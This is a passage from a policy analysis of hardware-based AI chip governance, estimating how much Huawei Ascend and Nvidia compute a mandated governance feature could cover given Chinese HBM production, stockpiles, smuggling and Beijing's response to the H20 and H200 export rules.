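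Epoch AI calls the smuggling case implausibly large because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 case is a rough calculation. It assumes that China's capacity to make this kind of memory grows 18-fold from the end of 2026, that Ascend performance keeps doubling with each generation, and that Nvidia's production stays flat for two years. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, coverage would be between 92 and 94 percent.

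Coverage could therefore rise for a couple of years and then fall. A government that judged a mandate by 2028 figures might conclude that Chinese production hardly mattered, then find the gap in coverage several times larger by 2030.

Huawei has since brought part of its plan forward. It now intends to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that the training version will arrive three quarters early. It also describes a yearly schedule of new chips through 2029 and Huawei's admission that supply can't keep up with demand.

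The earlier date probably changes the totals only a little. Each generation is supposed to double the computing power of the last, so a 960 should equal about one H100, or about half an H100 more than a 950. If Huawei made 500,000 of them in 2027 instead of 950s, it would gain roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's output for 2026. The gain would be smaller if each 960 needed more memory than a 950. A launch date is also a poor guide to volume. The 950DT favoured by DeepSeek was due only in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expects just 320,000 for the year.

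### Whether the missing share could train a frontier model

A small share of the world's computing power can still be a lot of chips. Leading developers rarely publish how much computation their newest models take, so the example here is a training run of 10²⁷ operations. That is 100 times the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The time it would take is:

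days = total operations ÷ (H100-equivalents × 989 × 10¹² × utilisation × 86,400)

The second term in the brackets is the H100's 16-bit speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves. The table uses an assumed utilisation of 30 percent, which may be too high for Ascends because Huawei's software is less mature.

| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Days for 10²⁶ | Days for 10²⁷ | Days for 10²⁸ |
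|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | 81,000 | 48 | 482 | 4,820 |
| A quarter of Huawei's 2026 output | 220,000 | 18 | 177 | 1,770 |
| All of Huawei's 2026 output | 880,000 | 4 | 44 | 443 |
| All Ascends from 2024 to 2026 | 1.59 million | 2 | 25 | 245 |

The first row is the size of a data center that DeepSeek is planning in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek wants it for operating finished models, but in theory it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks. A quarter of Huawei's annual output could complete a run of 10²⁷ in about six months. A run of 10²⁸ would be impractical because it would occupy the entire annual output for more than a year.

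Such a run would be much harder in practice than on paper. A quarter of the 2026 output would be about 370,000 chips of average performance, far more than the several thousand used in the training runs Huawei had disclosed as of July 2025. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese ones to run the trained models. The government would also have to take the chips from customers who already can't buy enough. These are good reasons to doubt that a Chinese company will do it soon, but a determined state could order the chips reallocated, and engineers are working on the other problems.

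Completing a run of 10²⁷ operations in six months takes about 217,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.9 percent of Nvidia's and Huawei's combined output for 2026. A mandate would have to cover more than 99 percent of that year's production to leave too few chips for the run. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, the chips Huawei makes that year could complete a run ten times larger in about a month.

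## High-bandwidth memory as a second control point

SMIC can make logic dies for Huawei without a certified plant, but in 2026 Huawei doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. Three foreign companies dominate the HBM market. SK Hynix took 50 percent of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If governments told these three to sell HBM only for accelerators with the governance feature, a mandate might reach some chips whose logic dies come from SMIC. How many it would reach depends on how much foreign memory Huawei still uses.

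### How manufacturers make HBM

HBM starts as DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The extra work comes after the memory cells are finished:

1. The manufacturer etches deep, narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical wires are called through-silicon vias.
2. It grinds the back of the wafer until the silicon is only tens of micrometres thick, then etches away a little more to expose the ends of the vias.
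3. It cuts out the dies and stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which connects the stack to the accelerator. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.

A single bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 95 percent chance of working, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 54 percent of twelve-layer stacks would. A company that makes good DRAM can therefore still struggle to make HBM.

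### The controls of December 2024

The United States began to control HBM with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with the HBM part. Anyone sending HBM to China now needs a licence, which the bureau refuses by default if the recipient is a Chinese company. The rule also covers memory made in South Korea using American technology.

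The rule defines HBM by its bandwidth density:

bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

The rule covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standards. The bureau chose density because a designer could get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. Each of the eight stacks in an Ascend 910C supplies about 400 gigabytes per second from an area of roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 3.6. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the limit.

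HBM already packaged with a processor is exempt because the rules for finished chips apply instead. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* reports that smugglers exploit this difference between loose and packaged memory.

The same rule restricts some of the machines that make HBM, including tools that etch vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* points out that the US government oddly left CXMT, China's leading DRAM company, off the Entity List while putting XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, under its strictest equipment restrictions.

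### Selling memory on condition

The bureau states that it wants to slow China's production of advanced AI chips. It doesn't offer Huawei memory in return for a governance feature. But the rule includes an exception for less sensitive uses, and this is the nearest legal model for a conditional sale. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, a company based in the United States or certain friendly countries can send HBM with a density below 3.3 to China without a licence if:

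- the company that designs the finished chip buys the memory directly, with no distributor in between
- the memory goes straight to the packaging site, which cannot be in a Chinese plant that also produces advanced chips
- the finished chip stays below the thresholds in ECCN 3A090

A packager from the United States or a friendly country has to confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other packager has to send the finished chips back to the exporter, which counts the memory stacks inside them. If more than 1 percent are missing, the exporter must resolve the discrepancy before sending more memory or passing on the chips. If it can't, it has 60 days to report the problem.

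A mandate could keep most of this and replace the performance limit with a test for the governance feature. The exporter would release the finished accelerators only after each one had answered a challenge with its registered key.

The count would need more work. If suppliers sent 10 million stacks a year, 1 percent would be 100,000, enough for 12,500 Ascend 910Cs. Genuine losses are also much larger than 1 percent. Epoch AI assumes that 20 percent of Ascends fail in packaging, so the packager would have to return the failed packages too, or destroy them in front of an inspector. Otherwise it could report good stacks as scrap and use them elsewhere.

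A lock in the base die could make stolen stacks less useful. Nvidia is already developing custom base dies that take over some memory control from the logic die, so the base die has room for more circuits. In principle, a stack could stay disabled until it verified that it was connected to an approved accelerator. The accelerator's designer would have to cooperate, and the lock would not affect stacks that China already has.

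### The 13 million stacks

Patel and colleagues estimate that Chinese companies had obtained 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that is enough for about 1.6 million of them.

Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Those stacks alone could supply 875,000 910Cs, more than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025. The rush was predictable. Press reports had described the coming restrictions for months, and Rhodium Group, writing during that month, predicted a "furious rush" and noted that Huawei and others had reportedly been stockpiling since early 2024. Announcing a condition on memory sales in advance would probably set off the same rush, so the condition would have to apply from the day it was announced.

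Epoch AI works out what remained of the stockpile at the start of 2026 as follows:

| Step | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share, at 80% of 13 million | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with four stacks each | 1.5 million |
| Used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, with eight stacks each | 6.1 million |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 million |

The middle rows include the 20 percent of packages that fail. At the same failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in some of its 2025 chips, which left enough of the stockpile to make that many more.

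### Where the memory in the 2026 Ascends comes from

The resulting 430,000 910Cs are one part of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. The other parts use different memory:

| Source of memory | Ascend version | Chips | Share of chips | Share of computing power | Share of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 29% | 39% | 36% |
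| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 16% | 14% | 25% |
| Foreign HBM, newly smuggled | 950DT | 80,000 | 5% | 5% | 8% |

The computing power column uses the same conversion to H100-equivalents as before.

A perfectly enforced condition on foreign HBM would therefore have affected 510,000 chips, about a third of the total. Those chips account for 43 percent of the total computing power, because most of them are the faster 910Cs.

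Those shares would apply only if the condition had already been in force when China was building its stockpile in 2024. A condition that began in January 2026 would have been too late for the 910Cs. It could have affected only the 80,000 chips with newly smuggled memory, which was already illegal to sell to Huawei.

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI took the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory and converted it into gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. If the distributors charged more than $15, the same revenue would mean less memory. Reuters' sources say HBM can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels in China.

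Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, quotes a Shenzhen broker who put the price of HBM at about $4,000 in November. If that is the price of one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the entire accelerator. Stan also reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM, which suggests a severe shortage. This would also make a conditional sale harder to police, because the buyers would be dozens of customers rather than one chip designer.

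### How soon Chinese memory can take over

In December 2024, Rhodium Group judged that no Chinese company could make HBM2E, the type in Huawei's stockpile. Less than two years later, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, which is two generations newer, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, an early run before a process is fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* reports that CXMT had moved on to limited production by early December 2026.

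The quality of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory is still poor. Reuters' sources put its yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. The weaker performance matters less for Huawei than it would for Nvidia, since Epoch AI thinks HBM3-class memory is good enough for Huawei's 950DT. CXMT's decision to go ahead at such low yields also shows how much Chinese chip designers will pay for memory.

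CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind Patel and colleagues' estimates, expects 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

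By a rough calculation, each of those wafers could supply memory for about 3.6 accelerators. The formula used earlier for logic dies gives about 579 memory dies of 110 square millimetres per wafer, enough for 72 eight-layer stacks. At a yield of 25 percent, 18 of those stacks work. Each 950DT needs four stacks, and a fifth of the packages fail.

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month | Wafers per month for Huawei, including XMC's | 950DTs per year at 25% yield | 950DTs per year at 70% yield |
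|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30,000 | 25,500 | 1.1 million | 3.1 million |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 44,000 | 1.9 million | 5.3 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 3.3 million | 9.1 million |

These are year-end rates. Calendar-year totals are much lower because production grows during the year and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing an accelerator. Adjusting for both cuts its 2026 estimate by a factor of four. A quarter of 1.1 million is about 280,000, close to its figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM.

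Yield matters as much as new factories. If CXMT reached SK Hynix's yield, it would get almost three times as much memory from the same wafers. But Huawei's newer chips need more memory. Its 2025 roadmap gave the Ascend 960 three times the memory of the smaller 950DT but only twice the computing power. At the wafer rate for the end of 2027, Huawei could make between 640,000 and 1.8 million Ascend 960s a year, depending on yield, and each would equal about one H100. Epoch AI projects just under 1 million H100-equivalents for 2028, which is within that range.

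Equipment controls could slow this expansion, but they have gaps. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024 and could still buy leading equipment for making vias from Japanese suppliers. Epoch AI lists via-etching tools from the American company Lam Research as controlled and those from Tokyo Electron as uncontrolled. Most of the machines that align and bond the layers are also uncontrolled. If CXMT can't get the newest bonding tools, it can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost.

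Foreign memory therefore gives outsiders less influence each year. Most of Huawei's accelerators used it in 2025, and in 2026 the ones that use it will provide 43 percent of the total computing power of Huawei's accelerators. From 2027, once the stockpile has run out, Huawei will get only the foreign memory that smugglers can deliver. Huawei's memory shortage should last longer than outsiders' influence. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and that it will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then, weak logic dies will also increasingly limit Huawei.

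### Accelerators without HBM

Half of the Ascends in the 2026 estimate use no HBM. The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT, but its 128 gigabytes of memory probably resemble LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones. Epoch AI bases this partly on a purported photograph in which the memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities, and Ma reports that in September CXMT announced two new versions, each holding 24 gigabits. About 43 such chips would provide the 950PR's capacity.

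The tradeoff is lower memory bandwidth. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes per second, half as much as the 910C and 40 percent as much as the 950DT. Whether that matters depends on which stage of inference the chip is running.

In the first stage, called prefill, the model can process all the tokens (words or parts of words) in the user's prompt at the same time, so the chip uses each weight it fetches from memory in many calculations. In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again, along with the data it has stored about the conversation so far.

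Repeating the earlier V100 calculation with 8-bit weights, which need two operations per byte, shows where the 950's 1,000 trillion operations per second become the bottleneck:

950PR: 1,000 ÷ (1.6 × 2) = about 310 tokens at a time

950DT: 1,000 ÷ (4 × 2) = 125 tokens at a time

A prompt of 2,000 tokens is well above both figures, so the two chips should take about the same time to process it. They differ in how fast they generate the answer. With 80 gigabytes of weights in memory, a 950PR would need 50 milliseconds to read them for each token, so it could generate at most 20 tokens per second for a single user. A 950DT would need 20 milliseconds and could generate at most 50 tokens per second.

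An operator can serve many users at once with each reading of the weights. That helps the 950PR, but each user's notes are separate, so long conversations still use a lot of bandwidth. Operators would naturally use 950PRs for prefill and pass the work to 950DTs for decode, which seems to be why Huawei made two versions. Nvidia sells a similar chip, the RTX Pro 6000, with the same memory bandwidth as the 950PR.

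Much of the arithmetic in ordinary training resembles prefill, because the model processes long texts in large batches. But developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, which is decode work, and learns from the ones that score well. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for this kind of training and for large-scale inference with leading models. They made this judgement before the 950PR went on sale. It seems reasonable for a system with 950PRs alone, but too strong for one that combines the two versions.

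A condition on HBM would not apply to the 950PR. Extending it to LPDDR would be impractical because phones worldwide use the same memory, and pointless when the supplier is Chinese. The HBM shortage mainly limits how much memory bandwidth Huawei can sell. If Huawei wanted only arithmetic throughput, it could put far more of SMIC's dies into 950PRs. Its roadmap through 2029 shows no sign of such a shift, although Epoch AI notes that roadmaps can change if memory is scarce enough.

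### Slowing production or adding the feature

Refusing to sell HBM reduces the number of Chinese accelerators, but it doesn't add a governance feature to the ones that still get made. Selling HBM on the condition that accelerators include the feature could put it on some of them. The two policies can produce almost the same coverage, as these scenarios for 2026 show. The last three assume that enforcement was perfect and started before the stockpiling did, and the last two also assume that Huawei accepts the condition.

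| Policy on foreign HBM | Huawei's output with the feature (H100-equivalents) | Huawei's output without it | Coverage, Nvidia and Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Epoch AI's estimate | 0 | 880,000 | 96% |
| Complete ban | 0 | 500,000 | 98% |
| Same amount of memory, sold on condition | 380,000 | 500,000 | 98% |
| Enough memory for 1 million 910Cs, sold on condition | 790,000 | 500,000 | 98% |

The 500,000 H100-equivalents without the feature come from the 950PR and the chips with Chinese HBM. Neither policy affects them. On paper, they provide more than twice the computing power the earlier example needed for a training run of 10²⁷ operations in six months, though three-quarters of it is in 950PRs.

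The policies differ in how much computing power China ends up with. A complete ban would leave Huawei with 500,000 H100-equivalents, all of them outside the mandate. Under the policy in the last row, Huawei would have almost 1.3 million, and outsiders could verify or limit about 60 percent of that. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of China would prefer the ban, while one that wants to verify an agreement might accept the larger total if it trusted the feature on those chips to work.

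Conditional supply has one technical advantage. Petrie's guarantee chiplet, described earlier, would go beneath the HBM stacks. A foreign memory maker could deliver the stack and the chiplet as a single part, so the chiplet would come from a certified plant even if SMIC made the logic die. Inspectors would then need to watch the packager more closely than the foundry.

Suppliers could reach the other 500,000 only by refusing to sell HBM unless Huawei put the feature on every Ascend, including those with Chinese memory. China wants foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues report that it asked the United States to relax the HBM controls during trade talks, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. Even so, Huawei would have to put the feature on its whole product line in exchange for a part that CXMT is learning to make. Huawei has the most to gain from such a deal while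 CXMT is still throwing away most of the HBM3E it produces.

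## How buyers and governments respond to chips with outside controls

Selling chips with outside controls works only if buyers accept those controls. If one country or bloc imposes a mandate, customers elsewhere may prefer chips that a foreign government cannot track or limit. If that demand increases production at uncertified plants, the mandate will cover a smaller share of chips. Nobody has yet sold large numbers of accelerators with a compulsory governance feature, so the closest evidence is China's treatment of Nvidia chips that it only suspected of having one.

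### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20. The United States had let Nvidia resume H20 sales about two weeks earlier, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had reportedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature (TRT World, 2025). According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), a summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, so this one did not by itself stop anyone from buying the chip.

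Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone control them remotely. In August its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Both sides could be partly right. The H20 comes from the same Hopper family as the H100, so Nvidia could in principle add offline licensing to it with a firmware update. But this doesn't show that Nvidia has done so, and the regulator's statement cited proposals and expert opinion, not a test of an H20.

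Nvidia has since become more willing to track chips than to disable them. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) describe Nvidia software that can show which country a Blackwell chip is in but cannot turn the chip off. The company's November 2026 requirement for overseas cloud providers is also about location.

### The H200 rule

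In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing by default to license H200 exports to China and began to judge applications case by case. The text in the Federal Register (2026) covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to show that:

- the computing power it sends to China is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same product
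- the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them
- an independent American laboratory will check every shipment on US soil, though it may test only a sample
- the buyer has physical security and screens its users, including those who connect remotely
- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission

None of these conditions requires a governance feature. Tang and Tran expect them to be hard to enforce once the chips are in China, because owners can move chips and shell companies can hide the real users. A feature that reported a chip's location would help with the first problem. But Beijing had already objected when one was only proposed, and a suspicious buyer might also wonder what else could be done to a chip while it was at an American laboratory.

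### Nvidia's sales in China in 2026

Permission did not lead to sales at first. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reported in the spring that Nvidia had delivered no H200s under the new policy. The two governments' instructions conflicted: Washington wanted the chips used only inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware mainly for operations abroad. In July a US official said deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

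By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds of the rated computing power of Huawei's entire output for 2026.

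On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The sales were 2.2 percent of the $107.6 billion Nvidia earned from data centers that quarter.

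The revenue and the Hong Kong stockpile are hard to reconcile. An eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in China a year earlier, or roughly $37,500 per chip. At that price, the $2.4 billion in revenue would cover 64,000 chips, which fits the reported deliveries. But 600,000 chips would cost $22.5 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the stockpile as sold, or Reuters' two unnamed sources may have overstated its size.

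### Separating the causes

A new US export licence requirement interrupted Nvidia's sales of the H20 in April 2025, regardless of what customers thought of the chip.

In 2026, Chinese import policy limited sales more than US export policy did. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held back the chips. Reuters attributes this to concern about dependence on American technology. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Beijing also bans foreign chips from state-funded data centers.

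The November halt could have had American causes. It came a day after new US export rules and coincided with the creation of an Nvidia board committee on export controls, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid allegations that had increased scrutiny of the company's sales to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace". If the stockpile was as large as Reuters' sources said, Nvidia also had little reason to send more.

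The accusations do not seem to have frightened many private buyers. By late October an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan in China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Scarcity can push up prices even if some customers leave, but these companies still wanted Nvidia's hardware a year after the summons.

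Security fears are harder to rule out among government officials. In July, officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for inference, according to a report in The Information cited by Reuters. This looks like industrial policy, since it allows foreign chips for training, where Huawei's are weakest. It could also be a precaution, because shutting down inference chips would interrupt services that millions of people use. The same official can have both motives, and alleging a backdoor is a convenient way to justify a trade restriction.

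Import policy alone could greatly change coverage within China. The table shows coverage if a mandate had put the feature on every H200. It includes only H200s and Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026.

| H200s entering China | Basis | Coverage of this computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October | 7% |
| 200,000 | Upper end of the approvals reported in July | 19% |
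| 640,000 | Three foreign chips for every seven of Huawei's | 42% |
| 1 million | Approximate US cap, from an estimate cited by Tang and Tran | 53% |

### What would show that the feature itself changed demand

None of these chips had a known governance feature, so their sales cannot be used to measure the effect of one. The clearest test would be to sell the same accelerator with and without the feature, under the same licence terms. If customers paid more for the version without it, the price difference would measure how much they disliked the feature. Resale prices could provide similar evidence if a mandate began partway through a chip's production run.

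Nvidia's new tracking requirement may offer a rougher test, because it applies only to some customers. An analyst could compare orders before and after:

estimated effect = change in orders from affected customers − change in orders from similar unaffected customers

If orders fell by 10 percent among affected providers and by 4 percent among the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points. This estimate would be unreliable if another policy affected the two groups differently, as the US remote-access rule of 19 November probably did. A shift to Huawei Ascend chips would be stronger evidence than a fall in Nvidia orders, which could also happen because a provider cancelled a data center. Tender documents that rejected remote controls, or customers who returned after Nvidia removed a feature, would also be useful evidence.

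The Center for Cybersecurity Policy predicts that mandatory location features would push countries towards other suppliers, including Chinese ones. It argues that the features would add cost, use computing power and give hackers a new target. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The comparison supports the claim that customers dislike government access, but it is weaker evidence of how many would switch suppliers, because phone buyers could easily do without Clipper, while a company that rejects Nvidia's accelerators may have to wait a long time for Huawei's.

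### Why displacement may be small at first

Huawei already has more orders than it can fill because memory limits its output, so extra demand would mostly raise prices and lengthen waits. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips from TSMC. Even with spare memory and factory space, Huawei would need most of a year to respond to a surge in orders.

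Worldwide coverage would barely change if China refused every chip with the feature. Nvidia could sell most of those chips elsewhere. Even if it made 600,000 fewer H200s, coverage by computing power would stay at about 96 percent. Coverage would have fallen to 90 percent only if Huawei had made 2.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, almost three times its estimated output.

### How a mandate could speed up Chinese investment

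The longer-term danger is that a mandate gives Huawei and SMIC a more secure market. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The RTX Pro 5500 orders, at list price, are worth nearly three times the 2026 figure. If a mandate moved a third of that spending to Huawei, it would roughly double the company's AI chip revenue and help pay for new plants. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to reach 100,000 wafers a month on its 7- and 5-nanometre lines within two years and 500,000 by 2030, though it is hard to predict from such targets how many accelerators will be produced.

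Software makes a switch from Nvidia to Huawei harder to reverse. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that engineers could adapt it to Huawei's Ascend chips, but gave none to Nvidia or AMD. Once a company has rewritten its programs for Huawei's software, it has less reason to return to Nvidia, even if the mandate ends. Tang and Tran warn that each extra layer of monitoring can shorten how long American companies have influence over Chinese computing.

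However, much of this investment was under way without any mandate. Export controls had already made Nvidia an unreliable supplier, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to replace it. The feature would therefore strengthen that effort only somewhat in China. Once Huawei has enough chips to export, a mandate may change the most decisions in countries such as Malaysia, where companies can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

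### What could lead China to fit the feature

China might accept a feature that it helped to design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international team could build on open-source security projects such as OpenTitan or develop a new device, justifying each design choice to all sides. They note the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards, which gives other countries a reason to check more than the finished design.

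If the two sides could not work together, each could supply its own guarantee processor. Everything would pass through both, and the accelerator would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be of little use without a matching flaw in the other. Aarne and Petrie imagine the security overhead rising from 5 to 10 percent of the cost, which seems affordable. But either side could stop the machine by making its processor produce a different output, so this design protects better against secret cheating than against sabotage.

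They also suggest that each bloc could build the secure enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want enclosures its rival could not open. They reject the same arrangement for guarantee processors because one bloc might use a hidden flaw in the licensing system to restrict the other's chips.

What the feature can do matters as much as where it comes from. A verification-only version would let owners run anything they liked and report on it when asked. Another version could block certain uses under fixed rules that applied equally to every member. Beijing seems much more likely to accept either of these than a version that let Washington shut down chosen chips, which would confirm the fear that the Chinese regulator expressed in 2025.

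The H200 rule subjects Chinese buyers to American checks and offers China none in return. Under a mutual agreement, China could also verify the use of American chips. At 2026 production rates, Nvidia would put the feature on 26 times as much new computing power as Huawei, so China could inspect far more computing power than it opened to others. Beijing might still refuse any rules that preserved the American lead.

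Access to foreign chips is a weaker incentive than China's shortage suggests. Chinese companies want H200s, but their government has limited imports even after Washington cleared them. Tang and Tran think Beijing may use H200s as a temporary bridge while Chinese production grows. Newer chips might be more tempting, since servers with restricted Blackwells sold unofficially for more than 20 million yuan. An offer of access would affect coverage of Chinese production only if it required the feature on Ascends as well as on imports.

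The promise would also have to be credible. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the US government stopped H20 sales, allowed them again and then opened a route for H200 sales. Nvidia ended H200 shipments ten months later. Huawei would therefore be redesigning its products in return for supplies that an American president or company could withdraw. Long-term contracts, or a stock of chips released as Huawei met each stage of the agreement, would reduce that risk.

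### Leaving after joining

Even a jointly designed feature would not bind China permanently, because Aarne and Petrie concede that nothing technical stops a country with its own chip plants from later making chips without it. Chips that have the feature can enforce rules about their own updates, but they can't control whether SMIC includes it in new chips.

Where the feature sits would affect how quickly China could leave. Suppose Huawei kept producing at its 2026 rate and wanted enough new, unrestricted chips for the earlier example, a six-month training run of 10²⁷ operations. That would take about three months of output. If the feature were on the logic die, the first chips without it would take another eight months to arrive, even if the new masks were ready, and the run would finish about 17 months after the first wafers started. If the feature were on the board, Huawei could mount its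 next packages on ordinary boards and finish the run in about nine months.

Those months matter because Aarne and Petrie rely on the threat of retaliation to deter violations. Other members could cut off foreign memory or chips, but that threat would weaken as Chinese production grew.

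## Rules that keep chips without the feature out of data centers

If China won't let anyone fit the governance feature at SMIC or Huawei, other governments could try to control where the finished chips run. A data center rule would stop operators from running large groups of powerful accelerators unless each chip had the feature or inspectors could monitor it from outside. The rule could apply equally to chips from any foundry, including an Ascend, an old Nvidia V100 or a rack of gaming cards. The duty would fall on the operator, so the rule would need the cooperation of whichever government controls the site.

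Aarne and Petrie describe most of such a regime, because large stocks of ordinary chips would make it easy to avoid their guarantee processors.

### A census of existing chips

Governments would first have to find out who owns the world's accelerators. Aarne and Petrie's census of chip makers' records would have a fairly low threshold for registration, because listing a chip takes little effort and inspectors will already know where to find it if it later proves more dangerous than expected. The register also has to name each chip's owner, because members can't retaliate for a violation unless they know who controls the chips.

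Even a census that found 99 percent of chips could miss enough for a large training run. Nvidia and Huawei together made about 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, according to the earlier estimates. Missing 1 percent of them would leave out about 239,000, slightly more than the 217,000 needed for a six-month training run of 10²⁷ operations. The missing chips would matter much more if one government had hidden them than if they belonged to hundreds of small companies.

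Sales records are a poor guide to smuggled chips because they show only the first buyer, which may have been a shell company. The present owners would have little reason to come forward without an amnesty. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that smuggled chips provide about 22 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. The think tank expected those companies' total computing power to reach 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, so the smuggled part would be about 1 million, more than Huawei's output for the year.

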